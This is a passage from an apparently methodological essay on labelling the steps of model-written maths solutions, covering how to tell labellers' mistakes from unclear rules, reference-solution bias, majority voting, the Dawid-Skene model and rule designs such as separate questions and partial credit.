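- In 8, it belonged to an exploratory attempt, or the solution repaired it before the end.
- In 7, it was a supplementary claim.
- In 7, it was a numerical or algebraic error that did not change the requested conclusion.
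- In 2, it was a substantive failure in the argument for the answer.

Labellers following a lenient rule might accept many of the first 22, though not all of them are slips, and some would fail the test above. The sample is also small, and the lead author had to settle where the error was in 16 of the 24.

### Telling labellers to ignore nitpicks

OpenAI's instructions for the second phase of PRM800K include the heading "Focus on substance, not nitpicks", with examples. By itself, the heading favours accepting the perimeter calculation. But labellers must also mark a step Bad if it contains a wrong statement, even if most of the step is correct. One labeller could follow the heading and another the stricter instruction. Unless one of OpenAI's examples covers the case, the rule is unclear and neither labeller has made a mistake.

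OpenAI returned to nitpicks in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), which describes CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4 and trained to write comments on faults in code. Contractors rated critiques from 1 to 7 on several features, including whether they contained nitpicks or invented bugs. OpenAI's announcement, *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4*, defines nitpicks as "small complaints that are unhelpful" and reports that CriticGPT produced fewer of them.

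Catching more bugs usually meant accepting more nitpicks, because longer critiques covered more real problems but were also more likely to contain trivial or invented ones. McAleese and colleagues made the trade-off adjustable. They generated 28 sample critiques of each piece of code and chose the one with the highest value of

score from a reward model + λ × number of passages criticized

The researchers set the value of λ. Suppose one critique scores 2.0 and criticizes three passages, while a second scores 1.4 and criticizes five. With λ = 0.2, the totals are 2.6 and 2.4, so the first critique has the higher total. With λ = 0.4, they are 3.2 and 3.4, so the second does. The version of CriticGPT that the researchers mainly used criticized an average of four passages per critique.

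When contractors started from CriticGPT's comments, they often deleted some, and the resulting critiques contained fewer nitpicks and invented bugs than those the model wrote alone. For code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. That figure measures overall quality, although they were told to favour critiques that were accurate, comprehensive, concise and free of nitpicks.

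According to AIwire (2024), contractors agreed markedly more often on whether a critique had caught a particular known bug than on features such as nitpicks. The comparison is uneven, because they had a description of the bug but nothing similar to help them recognize a nitpick, and findings about code may not carry over to mathematics. Still, the result suggests that telling labellers to ignore nitpicks may only shift their disagreement from what counts as an error to what counts as a nitpick. The test for harmless slips gives them something more definite to check.

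### Showing or withholding a reference solution

When a solution uses an unusual method, the label can depend on what the labeller has to compare it with. Lightman and colleagues gave labellers only the final answer for comparison, to avoid biasing them. Seeing the answer can help labellers clear up their own misunderstandings.

The problem about the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000 shows how the bias could arise. The reference solution, which OpenAI published with the data, factors 200,000 into 2⁶ × 5⁵, counts the 2s and 5s in 20!, and takes the lower power of each. Now suppose a model writes this instead:

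- 20! ends in exactly four zeros, so both numbers are divisible by 10,000.
- Dividing by 10,000 turns 200,000 into 20, and turns 20! into a number that is a multiple of 4 but not of 5.
- The greatest common factor of these two results is 4, so the answer is 4 × 10,000 = 40,000.

This route is correct and arguably neater. A labeller comparing it with the reference will find the same answer but none of the same steps. She may mark the second step wrong because she expects a prime factorization, although this route doesn't need a full one. Without the reference, she would be more likely to check whether the step is true, which she can do by counting factors.

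However, withholding the reference can slow labelling and lower its quality. Zheng and colleagues supplied references because their experts' hesitation had done both. They still told the experts to check each model-written solution step by step. Even with references, they discarded about 30% of solutions, mostly because they could not get three matching labels from five experts.

OpenAI handled the same difficulty by letting labellers give up on a problem if it was taking too long or the instructions were unclear. Lightman and colleagues excluded from the training data any labels for steps where a labeller couldn't complete the task. This avoids guesses, but it probably removes unusual methods more often than standard ones, because labellers are more likely to get stuck on the unusual ones.

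Neither team reports collecting labels for the same solutions both with and without references, so the size of the bias is unknown. Yeadon and colleagues found that a supplied answer strongly sways AI checkers, even when it is wrong, but they didn't test this on people.

References can also contain errors. Of the 99 physics questions that Yeadon and colleagues reviewed closely, 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or physically impossible. Another question, about how many cycles of stress a material can survive, required solvers to assume a maximum. The reference used 10⁷ cycles, but 10⁶ is an equally standard choice, so a correct solution could differ from the reference answer. The researchers dropped questions like this one.

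Showing labellers the reference is more common in the projects described here. Uesato and colleagues did so for grade-school problems, and Chen and colleagues did so when they collected step labels to compare with *AutoPRM*. INSAIT also shows graders a reference where possible, but warns them that it may contain mistakes and that any valid proof counts. That warning addresses the bias directly, although nobody knows how well it works. A project could also have labellers record a label before they see the reference and then let them revise it, which would show how often the reference changed a label and in which direction.

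### A valid method that becomes circular

Sometimes a labeller can't judge a method without knowing what the solution is for. L'Hôpital's rule is a standard way to find the limit of a fraction f(x)/g(x) when the top and bottom both tend to 0. Under suitable conditions, the fraction has the same limit as f′(x)/g′(x), the derivative of the top divided by the derivative of the bottom.

Suppose the task is to find the limit of sin x / x as x tends to 0. The derivative of sin x is cos x and the derivative of x is 1, so L'Hôpital's rule replaces the fraction with cos x / 1, which tends to 1. The answer is right and the calculation is acceptable.

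Now suppose the task is to prove that the derivative of sin x is cos x. By definition, the derivative is the limit, as h tends to 0, of

(sin(x + h) − sin x) / h = sin x × (cos h − 1)/h + cos x × (sin h)/h

To finish, the writer has to show that (cos h − 1)/h tends to 0 and (sin h)/h tends to 1. Using L'Hôpital's rule for the second limit requires the derivative of sine, which is what the writer set out to prove. The line is the same as in the first task except for the variable name, and every equation in it is true, but here the argument is circular.

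The calculation in the first task isn't circular, because textbooks prove the derivative of sine without L'Hôpital's rule, usually by comparing areas in a circle, and a solution can rely on that proof. Some teachers reject this calculation too, because the limit of sin x / x at 0 is by definition the derivative of sine at 0, so anyone who knows the derivative already knows the limit. They are right that the calculation explains little, but labellers who mark the step wrong are applying their own standard unless the labelling rule or the task restricts what the solution may assume.

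The proof isn't always circular either. Some advanced courses define sine as the infinite series x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − … and find its derivative by differentiating each term. If a solution has already done this, using L'Hôpital's rule is unnecessary but harmless. The labeller has to check how the solution defines sine and what it has established before the step.

The hardest case is a task that asks for a *proof* that sin x / x tends to 1. The short calculation may be the intended proof in a course where students have just learned L'Hôpital's rule, but it assumes too much in a course that is building up to the derivative of sine. If the problem doesn't specify what may be assumed, labellers are in the same position as Weber's mathematicians with the skipped theorem.

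Labelling rules also differ on the circular proof. Zheng and colleagues count invalid deductions as errors, so their experts would probably mark the step that uses L'Hôpital's rule. Yeadon and colleagues look for false claims and tolerate omitted proofs, so the step could pass under their rule unless the solution also contains the false claim that the derivative was established independently.

### Unfamiliar, forbidden and invalid methods

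When a labeller objects to a method such as L'Hôpital's rule, she may mean that she doesn't know it, that the task doesn't allow it, or that it doesn't work here. Only the last is always a mathematical fault, but if she can only choose between "correct" and "wrong", she may mark the step "wrong" in all three cases.

| Task | Objection | What the labeller should do |
|---|---|---|
| Find the limit of sin x / x. | "I've never heard of this rule." | Look it up, or pass the solution to someone else |
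| Find the limit of sin x / x without using L'Hôpital's rule. | "The task forbids this." | Accept the mathematics, and check whether the labelling rule penalizes breaking the task's conditions |
| Prove that the derivative of sin x is cos x. | "This assumes what it has to prove." | Mark the step wrong if the labelling rule covers invalid inferences |
| Find the limit of (x + 1)/(x + 2) as x tends to 0. | "The rule doesn't apply here." | Mark the step wrong |

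In the last row, L'Hôpital's rule would give 1, but the limit is 1/2. The rule doesn't apply because neither the numerator nor the denominator tends to 0. A labeller who has just looked up the rule could easily miss this, so labellers have to check a theorem's conditions as well as its existence.

INSAIT handles unfamiliar methods separately. A grader can tick a box marked "Out-of-Depth" if a solution requires knowledge they don't have, and the problem goes to another judge. The guide allows this when studying the topic would take too long, but not when the grader hasn't looked up a well-known theorem.

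Graders are less lenient about obscure theorems. INSAIT's graders mark a proof incorrect if it cites a theorem that they can't immediately find online, and OpenAI similarly instructed PRM800K labellers to reject theorems that they couldn't find with a quick search. Under such rules, a valid but unfamiliar method can count as wrong. The rules protect labellers from invented citations, which are a real danger with language models. But they also make the label depend partly on how famous a theorem is, so a process reward model trained on such labels may learn to prefer well-known methods.

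OpenAI's labellers could also flag a step that they didn't know how to label, but they rarely did. They may have rarely seen such a step, or they may have guessed, since they had instructions to use the "Unsure" option sparingly. A guess looks the same in the data as a label from someone who understood the method.

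## Telling a labeller's mistake from an unclear rule

Labelling projects usually publish how often their labellers agree. That figure doesn't show whether the labellers made mistakes or the rule was unclear, because both problems can produce the same rate.

### Two causes, one agreement rate

In two hypothetical cases, labellers can mark a step only as correct or wrong. In case A, the rule is clear for every step, but each labeller independently gives the wrong label on 10% of steps. In case B, nobody makes a mistake, but the rule allows both labels for 36% of steps. On those steps, each labeller is independently equally likely to choose either label. All labellers agree on the other 64%.

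Two labellers in case A disagree when exactly one of them errs, and two labellers in case B disagree on half of the contested steps:

- Case A: 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18
- Case B: 0.36 × 0.5 = 0.18

Raw agreement is therefore 82% in both cases. Kappa and alpha also depend on how common each label is, so they can't distinguish the cases either if the overall label shares match.

Adding a third labeller doesn't help. All three agree in case A if they are all right or all wrong, and in case B if the step is clear or three coin tosses match:

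- Case A: 0.9³ + 0.1³ = 0.73
- Case B: 0.64 + 0.36 × 2/8 = 0.73

These figures have to match. When three people split over two labels, exactly two of the three pairs disagree, so the disagreement rate for pairs determines how often trios split.

With four or more labellers, the votes split differently in the two cases. In case A, five labellers split 3–2 when either two or three of them err. There are ten ways to choose the two in the minority, so the probability of a 3–2 split is 10 × (0.1² × 0.9³ + 0.1³ × 0.9²) = 0.081. In case B, 20 of the 32 possible results of five coin tosses are 3–2 splits, so the probability is 0.36 × 20/32 = 0.225.

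| Result with five labellers | Case A: mistakes | Case B: unclear rule |
|---|---|---|
| All five agree | 59.05% | 66.25% |
| 4–1 split | 32.85% | 11.25% |
| 3–2 split | 8.10% | 22.50% |

Independent mistakes usually leave one person alone against four, while an unclear rule tends to divide people more evenly.

The difference matters because a majority vote works well in case A and badly in case B. In case A, the majority is wrong on 2.8% of steps with three labellers and 0.9% with five. In case B, if the project started again with new labellers, 18% of the majority labels would change, whether it used three labellers per step or thirty-three.

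A real project will probably have both labellers' mistakes and unclear rules. Suppose 36% of steps are contested and each labeller makes mistakes on 10% of the others. Then about 81% of the 3–2 splits come from contested steps, but only about 35% of the 4–1 splits do. A project with time to review a few hundred steps could look for unclear rules among the 3–2 splits first.

### What real labellers add

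Many real labellers lean consistently towards strict or lenient labels instead of tossing a coin, and this changes the pattern. Suppose three of the five labellers in case B always mark contested steps wrong and the other two always mark them correct. Every contested step then splits 3–2, which raises the share of steps with that split from 22.5% to 36%. Two strict labellers never disagree, while a strict and a lenient one disagree on 36% of steps. An average over all ten pairs would hide this difference, so a project should compare the pairs separately.

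Steps also differ in difficulty. If the rule were perfectly clear but 36% of steps were so hard that the labellers could only guess, the labels would look exactly like those in case B. A large share of 3–2 splits therefore shows that disagreement is concentrated on certain steps, but the cause could be either an unclear rule or difficult mathematics.

Several labellers can also make the same mistake. In the earlier example, L'Hôpital's rule gave the wrong limit for (x + 1)/(x + 2) because its conditions didn't hold. If four of five labellers look up the rule but overlook its conditions, they will split 4–1, and the one who disagrees will be right.

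Five labels are weak evidence about any one step, since even if labellers were evenly split on it, five of them would all agree one time in sixteen. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, measured how many labels per item a model needs in training before it learns which items people disagree about. On natural language inference data with 100 labels per item, improvement levelled off only at about 20 to 50 labels, and Kohli expects the exact numbers to differ for other tasks. Few projects could afford that many labels for every step of a solution. They can use the pattern of splits to find out what kind of problem they have, but they need other evidence to decide about a particular step.

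### Five labellers per step

Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024), in *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, collected such evidence for a dataset called REVEAL. It contains answers that three language models wrote to general-knowledge questions, including some that ask for a numerical estimate. The researchers ran three pilot rounds to select and train labellers, and then drew on a pool of 13 to get five labels per step. (They supplied about 5% of the labels themselves, with three per step.)

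The labelling consisted of two tasks. In the first, labellers judged whether each step was relevant, whether it introduced a fact, drew an inference or did both, and whether any inference was correct, assuming all the stated facts were true. In the second, labellers compared each factual step with up to three paragraphs from Wikipedia and marked it as fully supported, partially supported, contradicted or unsupported. In both tasks, they wrote a short justification for their labels.

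Krippendorff's alpha was 0.49 for factual steps and 0.46 for logical ones, which is low for trained labellers. Jacovi and colleagues counted a step as having low agreement if fewer than three labellers chose the same label. They moved any answer with such a step to a separate set, which removed 18% of answers from the main test.

Factual steps have four possible labels, so five labellers can easily fall short of the threshold of three matching labels. But an inference is either correct or incorrect, so when all five labellers judge one, at least three must agree. A 3–2 split over an inference therefore stays in the main test, although it is the result that most suggests an unclear rule. The logical steps that fell below the threshold may be ones that some labellers considered irrelevant or purely factual.

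Jacovi and colleagues then read the labels and justifications for every low-agreement step and assigned each step one or more causes. The last column below sorts these causes into mistakes and unclear rules. This sorting is an interpretation of their descriptions, not their own classification, and some entries are debatable.

| Cause of low agreement | Factual steps (199) | Logical steps (52) | Probable type |
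|---|---|---|---|
| Some labellers relied on general knowledge and others didn't | 25.6% | 15.4% | Unclear rule |
| The line between "partially supported" and "unsupported" | 23.6% | – | Unclear rule |
| The step needs specialized knowledge | 13.1% | 7.7% | Either |
| The step gives an approximate figure without a word such as "about" | 13.1% | – | Unclear rule |
| Unclear reference or standard | 12.6% | 30.8% | Unclear rule |
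| The step picks one value from a range in the source | 10.1% | – | Unclear rule |
| The step and the source refer to different times | 9.5% | 1.9% | Unclear rule |
| Display fault in the labelling software | 3.0% | – | Neither |
| How strictly to judge a figure that the step does call approximate | 1.5% | – | Unclear rule |
| The source supports the step only by implication | 1.5% | – | Either |
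| An earlier step contains an invalid inference | 0.5% | 28.8% | Mistake |
| A calculation or unit conversion that is hard to verify | – | 42.3% | Mistake |
| Whether the step is relevant | – | 23.1% | Unclear rule |

The line between "partially supported" and "unsupported" is an example of an unclear rule. A step was partially supported if the source backed all of its important information, and unsupported if any of that information was missing. Two labellers can agree on which words the source backs and still disagree about which are important. Similarly, one step calls Maradona a soccer player, while the source describes him as a former one. Nobody misread anything, but the instructions would have to specify whether the present tense is acceptable for a retired player.

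When labellers disagree about a calculation, at least one must have got it wrong or given up, because a calculation has a right answer. (Under OpenAI's instructions for PRM800K, labellers reject steps that take too long to check, so the same disagreement could come from the rule.) The entry for invalid earlier inferences counts as a mistake because labellers were asked to consider only the inference in the current step, and a labeller who marks a step down for an error two lines earlier has not followed that instruction.

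On this reading, the percentages work out at 227 causes for the factual steps, of which 191 are unclear rules and one is a mistake. The logical steps have 78 causes, including 37 unclear rules and 37 mistakes. Steps in mathematics are more like the logical ones, so a mathematics project should expect a fair number of mistakes even among its worst disagreements.

These proportions don't apply to disagreements in general. If one labeller slips, the other four labels still match, so carelessness rarely puts a step in the table. Jacovi and colleagues also inferred the causes from the written record, without asking the labellers.

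### Voting and discarding

Zheng and colleagues handled disagreement by voting. Three experts first looked for the earliest error in each solution. If their verdicts didn't match, the researchers added a fourth expert and then a fifth, stopping as soon as three agreed. They discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly because no three experts agreed. The table shows how often the first three experts were unanimous on the solutions the researchers kept.

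| Source of the problems | Solutions with an error | Solutions without an error |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH (competitions) | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiads) | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiads) | 47.8% | 80.1% |

Experts agreed less often on solutions with an error, partly because they had more ways to differ. Experts who think a solution is sound automatically agree with each other, but those who find an error must also choose the same step to agree, and the faulty Omni-MATH solutions have an average of 8.6 steps.

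The true rates of unanimity are lower, because the table leaves out every solution on which the experts never agreed. If Zheng and colleagues had discarded 30% of the faulty Omni-MATH solutions, the first three experts would have been unanimous on about 33% of the faulty solutions they started with. They report only the overall discard rate, but the rate was probably higher for the hardest problems, where even the solutions they kept needed more experts.

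Discarding solutions that fail the vote doesn't necessarily remove contested steps. A solution fails only if the five experts give at least three different verdicts, for example two for step 3, two for step 5 and one for "no error". If they differ only over whether step 3 needs a justification, each verdict is either "step 3" or "no error", so one of these gets at least three votes. The solution then stays in the dataset, though different experts might have given it the other label.

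The vote is more likely to remove solutions with several doubtful steps, because a strict expert may stop at an omission in step 2, a more lenient one at a loose argument in step 4, and a third at a false equation in step 6. It may also remove proofs with a missing assumption and solutions that were too hard for the experts to follow. Removing the hard ones makes the remaining labels more accurate, but removing those with several omissions makes the test less representative of how models write.

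We can't tell from the published data how many solutions were discarded because of a labeller's mistake and how many because of an unclear rule. The data contain only the solutions that passed the vote, and the experts did not have to record what type of error they had found. A second vote wouldn't settle the question. To find out, the researchers would need the discarded solutions, each expert's verdict and some record of the reasons.

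### Agreement when labellers see the same suggestions

For AgentProcessBench, two experts independently labelled every agent step. They gave the same label to 89.1% of steps, with a kappa of 0.767. Agreement was far higher than REVEAL's figures suggest, but the experts had official solutions to help them, along with labels written by three language models. Fan and colleagues provided this help because pilot studies had shown that steps in complex tasks were often ambiguous.

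Two labellers who see the same models' suggestions may agree because they both follow them. If neither can decide whether a failed search is neutral or wrong, and all the models marked it neutral, both may write "neutral". The step then counts towards agreement even though the rule is still unclear.

Fan and colleagues had told the experts to verify every step. They also point out that the final labels matched those of the three models on only 66.9% to 72.1% of steps, so the experts didn't copy every suggestion. But people are most likely to rely on a suggestion when they are unsure, and we can learn little about those cases from an average over all steps. The researchers could have tested this by having another pair of experts label some of the tasks without the suggestions.

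The two experts gave different labels to more than 900 of the 8,509 steps and settled these disagreements by discussion. With only two labellers per step, we can't tell from the figures which disagreements were labellers' mistakes and which came from an unclear rule. The discussions probably revealed this, so a one-word note on each disagreement would have been an easy way to record the evidence.

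### Asking for reasons

The most direct way to find the cause of a disagreement is to have labellers write down why they chose their labels. Someone can then check whether they disagree about the facts or only about what the rule requires.

Suppose a solution for the side of a square with area 9 includes the step "x² = 9, so x = 3." One labeller marks the step wrong and another marks it correct. To tell whether one of them made a mistake or the rule is unclear, we need to look at what they wrote.

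| Reason for "wrong" | Reason for "correct" | Probable cause |
|---|---|---|
| "x could also be −3." | "x is a length, so it can't be negative." | The first labeller forgot what x stands for |
| "The solution doesn't explain why x can't be −3." | "x is a length, so this is obvious." | The rule doesn't specify whether a writer may leave this out |

In the second row, both labellers know that x is a length, that −3 is impossible and that the solution doesn't mention it, so they disagree only about the rule.

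Labellers should write their reasons when they choose the label, before they see anyone else's. A reason written weeks later may be a defence of the label rather than the thought that led to it. Reasons are also useful when the labels match, because two people can mark a step as wrong for different faults, one of which may not exist.

The main drawback of asking labellers for reasons is the time it takes. In REVEAL, labelling one step took five to ten minutes, while OpenAI allowed 30 seconds to check a step in PRM800K. A project with a limited budget could ask labellers for reasons on a random sample of steps and on any step they have already disagreed on.

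### Asking labellers to judge the reasons

Reasons are more informative if labellers then judge them. Weber-Genzel and colleagues created VariErr NLI for this purpose. Four people labelled 500 pairs of sentences and explained each label in one sentence. They could give a pair more than one label, and wrote 1,933 explanations in total.

At least a month later, the same four labellers saw all the explanations for each item, including their own, without names, and judged whether each explanation made sense for its label. A label counted as an error for an item only if nobody who had given it still accepted their own explanation. The researchers also recorded whether at least two of the other three labellers accepted each explanation.

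In one item, labellers read that a newspaper's price for preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece" and had to decide whether it followed that preprints can cost as much as $5.

| Label | Explanation | Writer's later view | Accepted by the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows | "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper." | rejected | 0 |
| Contradicts | "The context says 5 or 6 cents, not $5." | rejected | 2 |
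| Neither | "The maximum cost of newspaper preprints is not given in the context." | accepted | 3 |

The first label is a plain mistake. The writer withdrew the second label, though two colleagues still found it reasonable. They may have missed the words "as low as", which the writer noticed on the second reading. A vote among the other three would have kept the label.

Labellers stood by 88.6% of the explanations they had written, and at least two colleagues accepted 82.8%. Labellers still found errors of their own in 188 of the 500 items. Agreement (alpha) was 0.35 for the original labels, 0.50 after the researchers removed labels that the labellers themselves had rejected, and 0.69 if they instead kept only labels that colleagues accepted. The rise to 0.69 is partly automatic, because removing labels that most colleagues reject is bound to raise agreement.

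Considerable disagreement remained after labellers withdrew their own mistakes. The average item still had 1.5 different labels, down from about 1.8. Some of the remaining disagreement may come from stubbornness, but much of it probably comes from sentences that allow more than one label. The researchers chose items on which earlier labellers had disagreed, so a typical dataset would have less disagreement.

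Explanations that colleagues rejected but their writers kept are worth reviewing separately. They made up 92 of the 153 explanations for "neither" that failed at least one of the two checks. In step labelling, the writer of such an explanation may be applying a private standard, or may be the only labeller who understood the instructions.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues also tested whether an unpopular label is usually a mistake. They ranked labels by how few of the four labellers had chosen them and checked the 100 least popular. The labellers who had chosen these labels later judged only 42 of them to be errors. That is well above the 15% for all labels, so unpopular labels are a sensible place to start looking for mistakes. But a project that treated every lone dissenter as wrong would usually have been wrong itself. Ranking labels by how few of the other labellers accepted the explanations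 for them found slightly more errors, 47 in the first 100.

For step labels, a project could run the same procedure on a few hundred steps. Each labeller spent about 15 hours on 500 items in the second round, compared with 26 hours in the first.

### Labelling the same step twice

A cheaper method is to give labellers some of the same steps again after a few weeks, without telling them. If a labeller changes her label, she either made a mistake or couldn't decide. If she gives the same label, she probably has a settled view, which may be a correct reading of the rule, a standard of her own or a persistent misunderstanding.

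The share of changed labels can't separate case A from case B. In case A, a labeller who errs at random on 10% of steps will give different labels to 18% of them when she labels them all twice. In case B, a labeller who tosses a coin on 36% of steps will also change 18% of her labels. But if one labeller changes her label on a step, the chance that a colleague also does so is still 18% in case A and 50% in case B, where the first change shows that the step is contested. A project should therefore look for steps on which several people change their labels.

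Labellers with fixed standards never change their labels on contested steps. They would each look perfectly reliable if they labelled the same data again, even if they disagreed on a third of it.

In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) used both rounds of VariErr NLI to estimate how much disagreement came from the items, the labellers and changes between rounds. They first counted a label as an error if it differed from the consensus. On their model's scale, the standard deviation was 0.74 between items, 0.30 between labellers and 0.22 between rounds. Most of the variation therefore came from differences in how hard or ambiguous the items were.

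They then counted a label as an error only if the labeller who wrote it later rejected it. With this definition, nearly all of the variation came from the labellers (1.19) rather than the items (0.05), because some labellers were much more willing than others to withdraw a label.

The odds that a label differed from the consensus were about nine times as high on ambiguous items as on other items. Part of this difference is circular, because the researchers used the labels themselves to identify ambiguous items. But the odds that labellers would reject their own labels were about a third lower on those items. Labellers who disagreed with the majority on an ambiguous item seldom rejected their own labels, which is hard to explain if most of those labels were slips.

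### Checking for consistent strictness

A project can find a strict or lenient labeller by checking who marked an error each time two labellers disagreed. Suppose two labellers differ on 40 steps. If both make random slips at the same rate, each should be the stricter one on about 20 steps. If one is stricter on 36, chance is a very unlikely explanation.

A careless labeller can look strict, though, because when most steps are correct, most random slips will be correct steps marked wrong. The project should also check how each labeller marked steps that contain an undisputed error, since a careless labeller will miss some that a strict one will catch.

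Chew and colleagues found that the four labellers of VariErr NLI differed greatly in how strictly they judged explanations. An average judge accepted a typical explanation about 90% of the time. From their estimates, a judge one standard deviation stricter would accept about 76%, and one equally far on the lenient side about 97%. The labels that each of the four wrote were almost equally acceptable to others, so a project that tests only the quality of people's own labels could miss these differences in strictness.

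Some pairs of people also accepted each other's explanations more often or less often than their general strictness would predict. Chew and colleagues see this as a sign of shared ways of interpreting the sentences, but caution that a shared shortcut or the same training could have the same effect. The 16 pairs in the analysis include each person judging their own work, so some of the effect may come from people preferring their own explanations. All these estimates are rough because they come from only four people and one task.

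REVEAL's published data include an anonymous identifier for each labeller, so anyone can run the same check on its steps. The check is impossible when a project publishes only final labels.

When one labeller is stricter than the others, who is right depends on the rule. If the rule requires a reason for every inference, and four of five labellers have been accepting obvious inferences without one, only the strict labeller is applying it correctly. If the rule permits both standards, none of the five has made a mistake.

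### Why statistical correction can mislead

A statistical model can instead be used to estimate which labellers are reliable. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) introduced the standard one. Dawid and Skene had medical records in mind, where several people may record different answers and nobody knows the true one.

The method starts with a guess at the true label of each step, such as the majority label. From this guess, it estimates how often each labeller marks correct steps as wrong and wrong steps as correct. It then uses those rates to recalculate the probability that each step is correct, giving more weight to reliable labellers, and repeats the two calculations until the estimates stop changing.

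The calculation assumes that each step has exactly one true label and that, given that label, the labellers' answers are independent. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls the independence assumption a simplification that has nevertheless proved very useful. Both assumptions hold in case A, and the method works well there.

A contested step breaks the first assumption, because the rule allows both labels. Suppose the model has estimated that each of five labellers is right 90% of the time and that both labels are equally common. Three labellers mark a contested step wrong and two mark it correct. The odds in favour of "wrong" are

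(0.9³ × 0.1²) / (0.1³ × 0.9²) = 9

so the model gives "wrong" a probability of 90% and puts most of the blame on the two labellers who chose "correct". With four labellers and a 2–2 split, it gives each label 50%. That looks like an admission that both are acceptable, but it only means that the model can't tell which two people made a mistake. In either case it assumes that two of them did.

If a project records every departure from the majority of five as a labeller's mistake, labellers in case A appear to err on 9.8% of steps, close to the true 10%. Labellers in case B appear to err on 11.3%, although they never make a mistake.

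Labellers with fixed standards fare even worse. Suppose 100 steps include 32 that are clearly correct, 32 that are clearly wrong and 36 contested ones that only strict labellers mark wrong, and three of the five labellers are strict. The model's best fit treats the strict majority's labels as the truth, so 68 steps count as wrong and the two lenient labellers miss 36 of them, or 53%. With three lenient labellers and two strict ones, the model would instead estimate that the strict pair wrongly reject 53% of correct steps. A manager who dismissed the pair as unreliable would get excellent agreement among the remaining labellers, but the rule they apply to contested steps would still be undocumented.

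The original model also assumes that a labeller's error rates are the same for every step. *HITSnDIFFs* (2024) points out that this makes the model unsuitable when every question can be different, as in a multiple-choice exam. Later models add a difficulty for each item, which helps with hard calculations. But they still assume that each step has one true label, so they treat a contested step as a very difficult one that half the labellers got wrong.

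A project also can't find its contested steps by reviewing only those where the model has low confidence. In the example with five labellers, the model assigned 90% probability to a label that the rule doesn't determine.

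## Rules and label schemes that reduce disagreement

A remedy for disagreement works only if it addresses the cause. Some remedies keep one of the competing labels and discard the rest, which raises measured agreement even though the labellers still disagree.

### Naming the reader and the results a solution may cite

A project can replace a phrase such as "obvious to an expert" with a named reader, such as a well-prepared olympiad contestant, and a test for which results a solution may use without proof. Two projects that grade proofs use different tests:

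- *RefGrader* (2025) allows only famous olympiad-level lemmas and theorems that are common knowledge. A solution can't rely on a blog post.
- *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), whose instructions largely match INSAIT's guide, allows any theorem that graders can find immediately online and that has a Wikipedia article.

Dirichlet's theorem on primes passes the second test because it has a Wikipedia article. Under the first, two graders could disagree about whether it is common knowledge. The Wikipedia test replaces a judgement about fame with a fact that anyone can look up. (It needs an exception for problems that ask for a proof of the theorem itself.)

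Skipped steps are harder to define. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, a proof loses about a point for skipping a step that follows "without much reasoning or manual work". It fails if it leaves out algebra-heavy computation, even if it outlines the method. Leaving out the expansion of the four brackets could fall under either rule. A project could settle such cases with examples of acceptable and unacceptable skips, for instance by letting a solution expand two brackets without showing the working, but not four.

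The models that wrote the proofs had instructions not to skip steps or call them trivial. This helps graders too, because unlike Weber's mathematicians, they don't have to guess what the writer was allowed to assume.

Naming the intended reader in the rule removes disagreements that come from unclear guidance about omissions. It also exposes private standards, because a labeller who rejects a permitted citation is clearly breaking the rule. It does not prevent oversights. Mahdavi and colleagues cite an estimate that human verdicts in this corpus are 90.4% accurate, so roughly one in ten is still wrong. The drawbacks are that someone has to write a standard for each level of problem, and that valid proofs fail if they rely on an obscure theorem.

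### Asking separate questions

Consider again the step "By symmetry, ab + bc + ca is largest at a = b = c", where a, b and c are non-negative and add up to 3. The claim is true, but symmetry alone doesn't establish it. Suppose four labellers judge the step:

- A accepts it because the conclusion is right.
- B rejects it because symmetry isn't a sufficient reason.
- C rejects it because she thinks the maximum is at a = 3, b = c = 0.
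- D accepts it because she knows that the expression has only one maximum, and she reads "by symmetry" as shorthand for that.

The table shows their answers to a single question and then to three separate ones.

| Labeller | Correct or wrong? | Is the claim true? | Does the stated reason establish it? | Is enough written out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct | yes | no | no |
| B | wrong | yes | no | no |
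| C | wrong | no | no | no |
| D | correct | yes | yes | yes |

The labellers split 2–2 on the single question. With three questions, A and B give identical answers because they disagreed only about what "correct" meant. B and C seemed to agree, but C has made a mistake that anyone can check, since the expression is 0 at her supposed maximum and 3 at a = b = c = 1. D still differs from A and B because the rule doesn't specify whether to take a stated reason literally.

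The question A and B disagreed about is now settled by the people running the project, who decide how to turn three answers into one step label. To train a process reward model, they might count a step as correct only if the first two answers are "yes". They make this choice once, instead of leaving each labeller to make it for every step, and they can change it later without collecting new labels.

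For REVEAL, Jacovi and colleagues separated logic from factual support and let different people judge them, because concentrating on one can interfere with judging the other. In one example, an answer gives the population of Texas as 39.53 million and California as 39.24 million, and concludes that Texas has more people. The figure for Texas is wrong, but the conclusion follows from the two figures, so it counts as logically correct. Agreement in REVEAL was still low, partly because some of the separate questions were unclear.

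The questions also have to cover the right properties. *General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting* (2024) describes an early automatic scheme in which a language model checks each step for relevance, accurate calculations and consistency with earlier steps. In a problem about the price of concert tickets, these checks catch a step about another customer's tickets and the false calculation 480 − 2 × 2 = 478. But the symmetry step would pass all three, because it is relevant, contains no calculation and contradicts no earlier step.

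Separate questions take longer to answer and create more chances for a false alarm. Suppose a labeller wrongly answers "no" to 2% of questions, independently, and a solution passes only if every answer is "yes". A sound ten-step solution would then fail 18% of the time with one question per step and 45% of the time with three. Mahdavi and colleagues saw a similar effect when a language model judged each step separately and accepted a proof only if every step passed. The proofs it accepted were more often correct, but it also rejected many more correct proofs.

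### Grading severity

Partial credit helps when labellers agree that a step has a flaw but disagree about whether the flaw is bad enough to fail the step. Gonzalez and colleagues gave their experts a scale that runs from 1.0 for a complete proof to 0 for one that relies on made-up facts, with 0.75 for a minor error and 0.25 for a severe failure. The grading instructions in *QED-Nano* (2026) call for "conservative partial credit" when a plausible step lacks justification.

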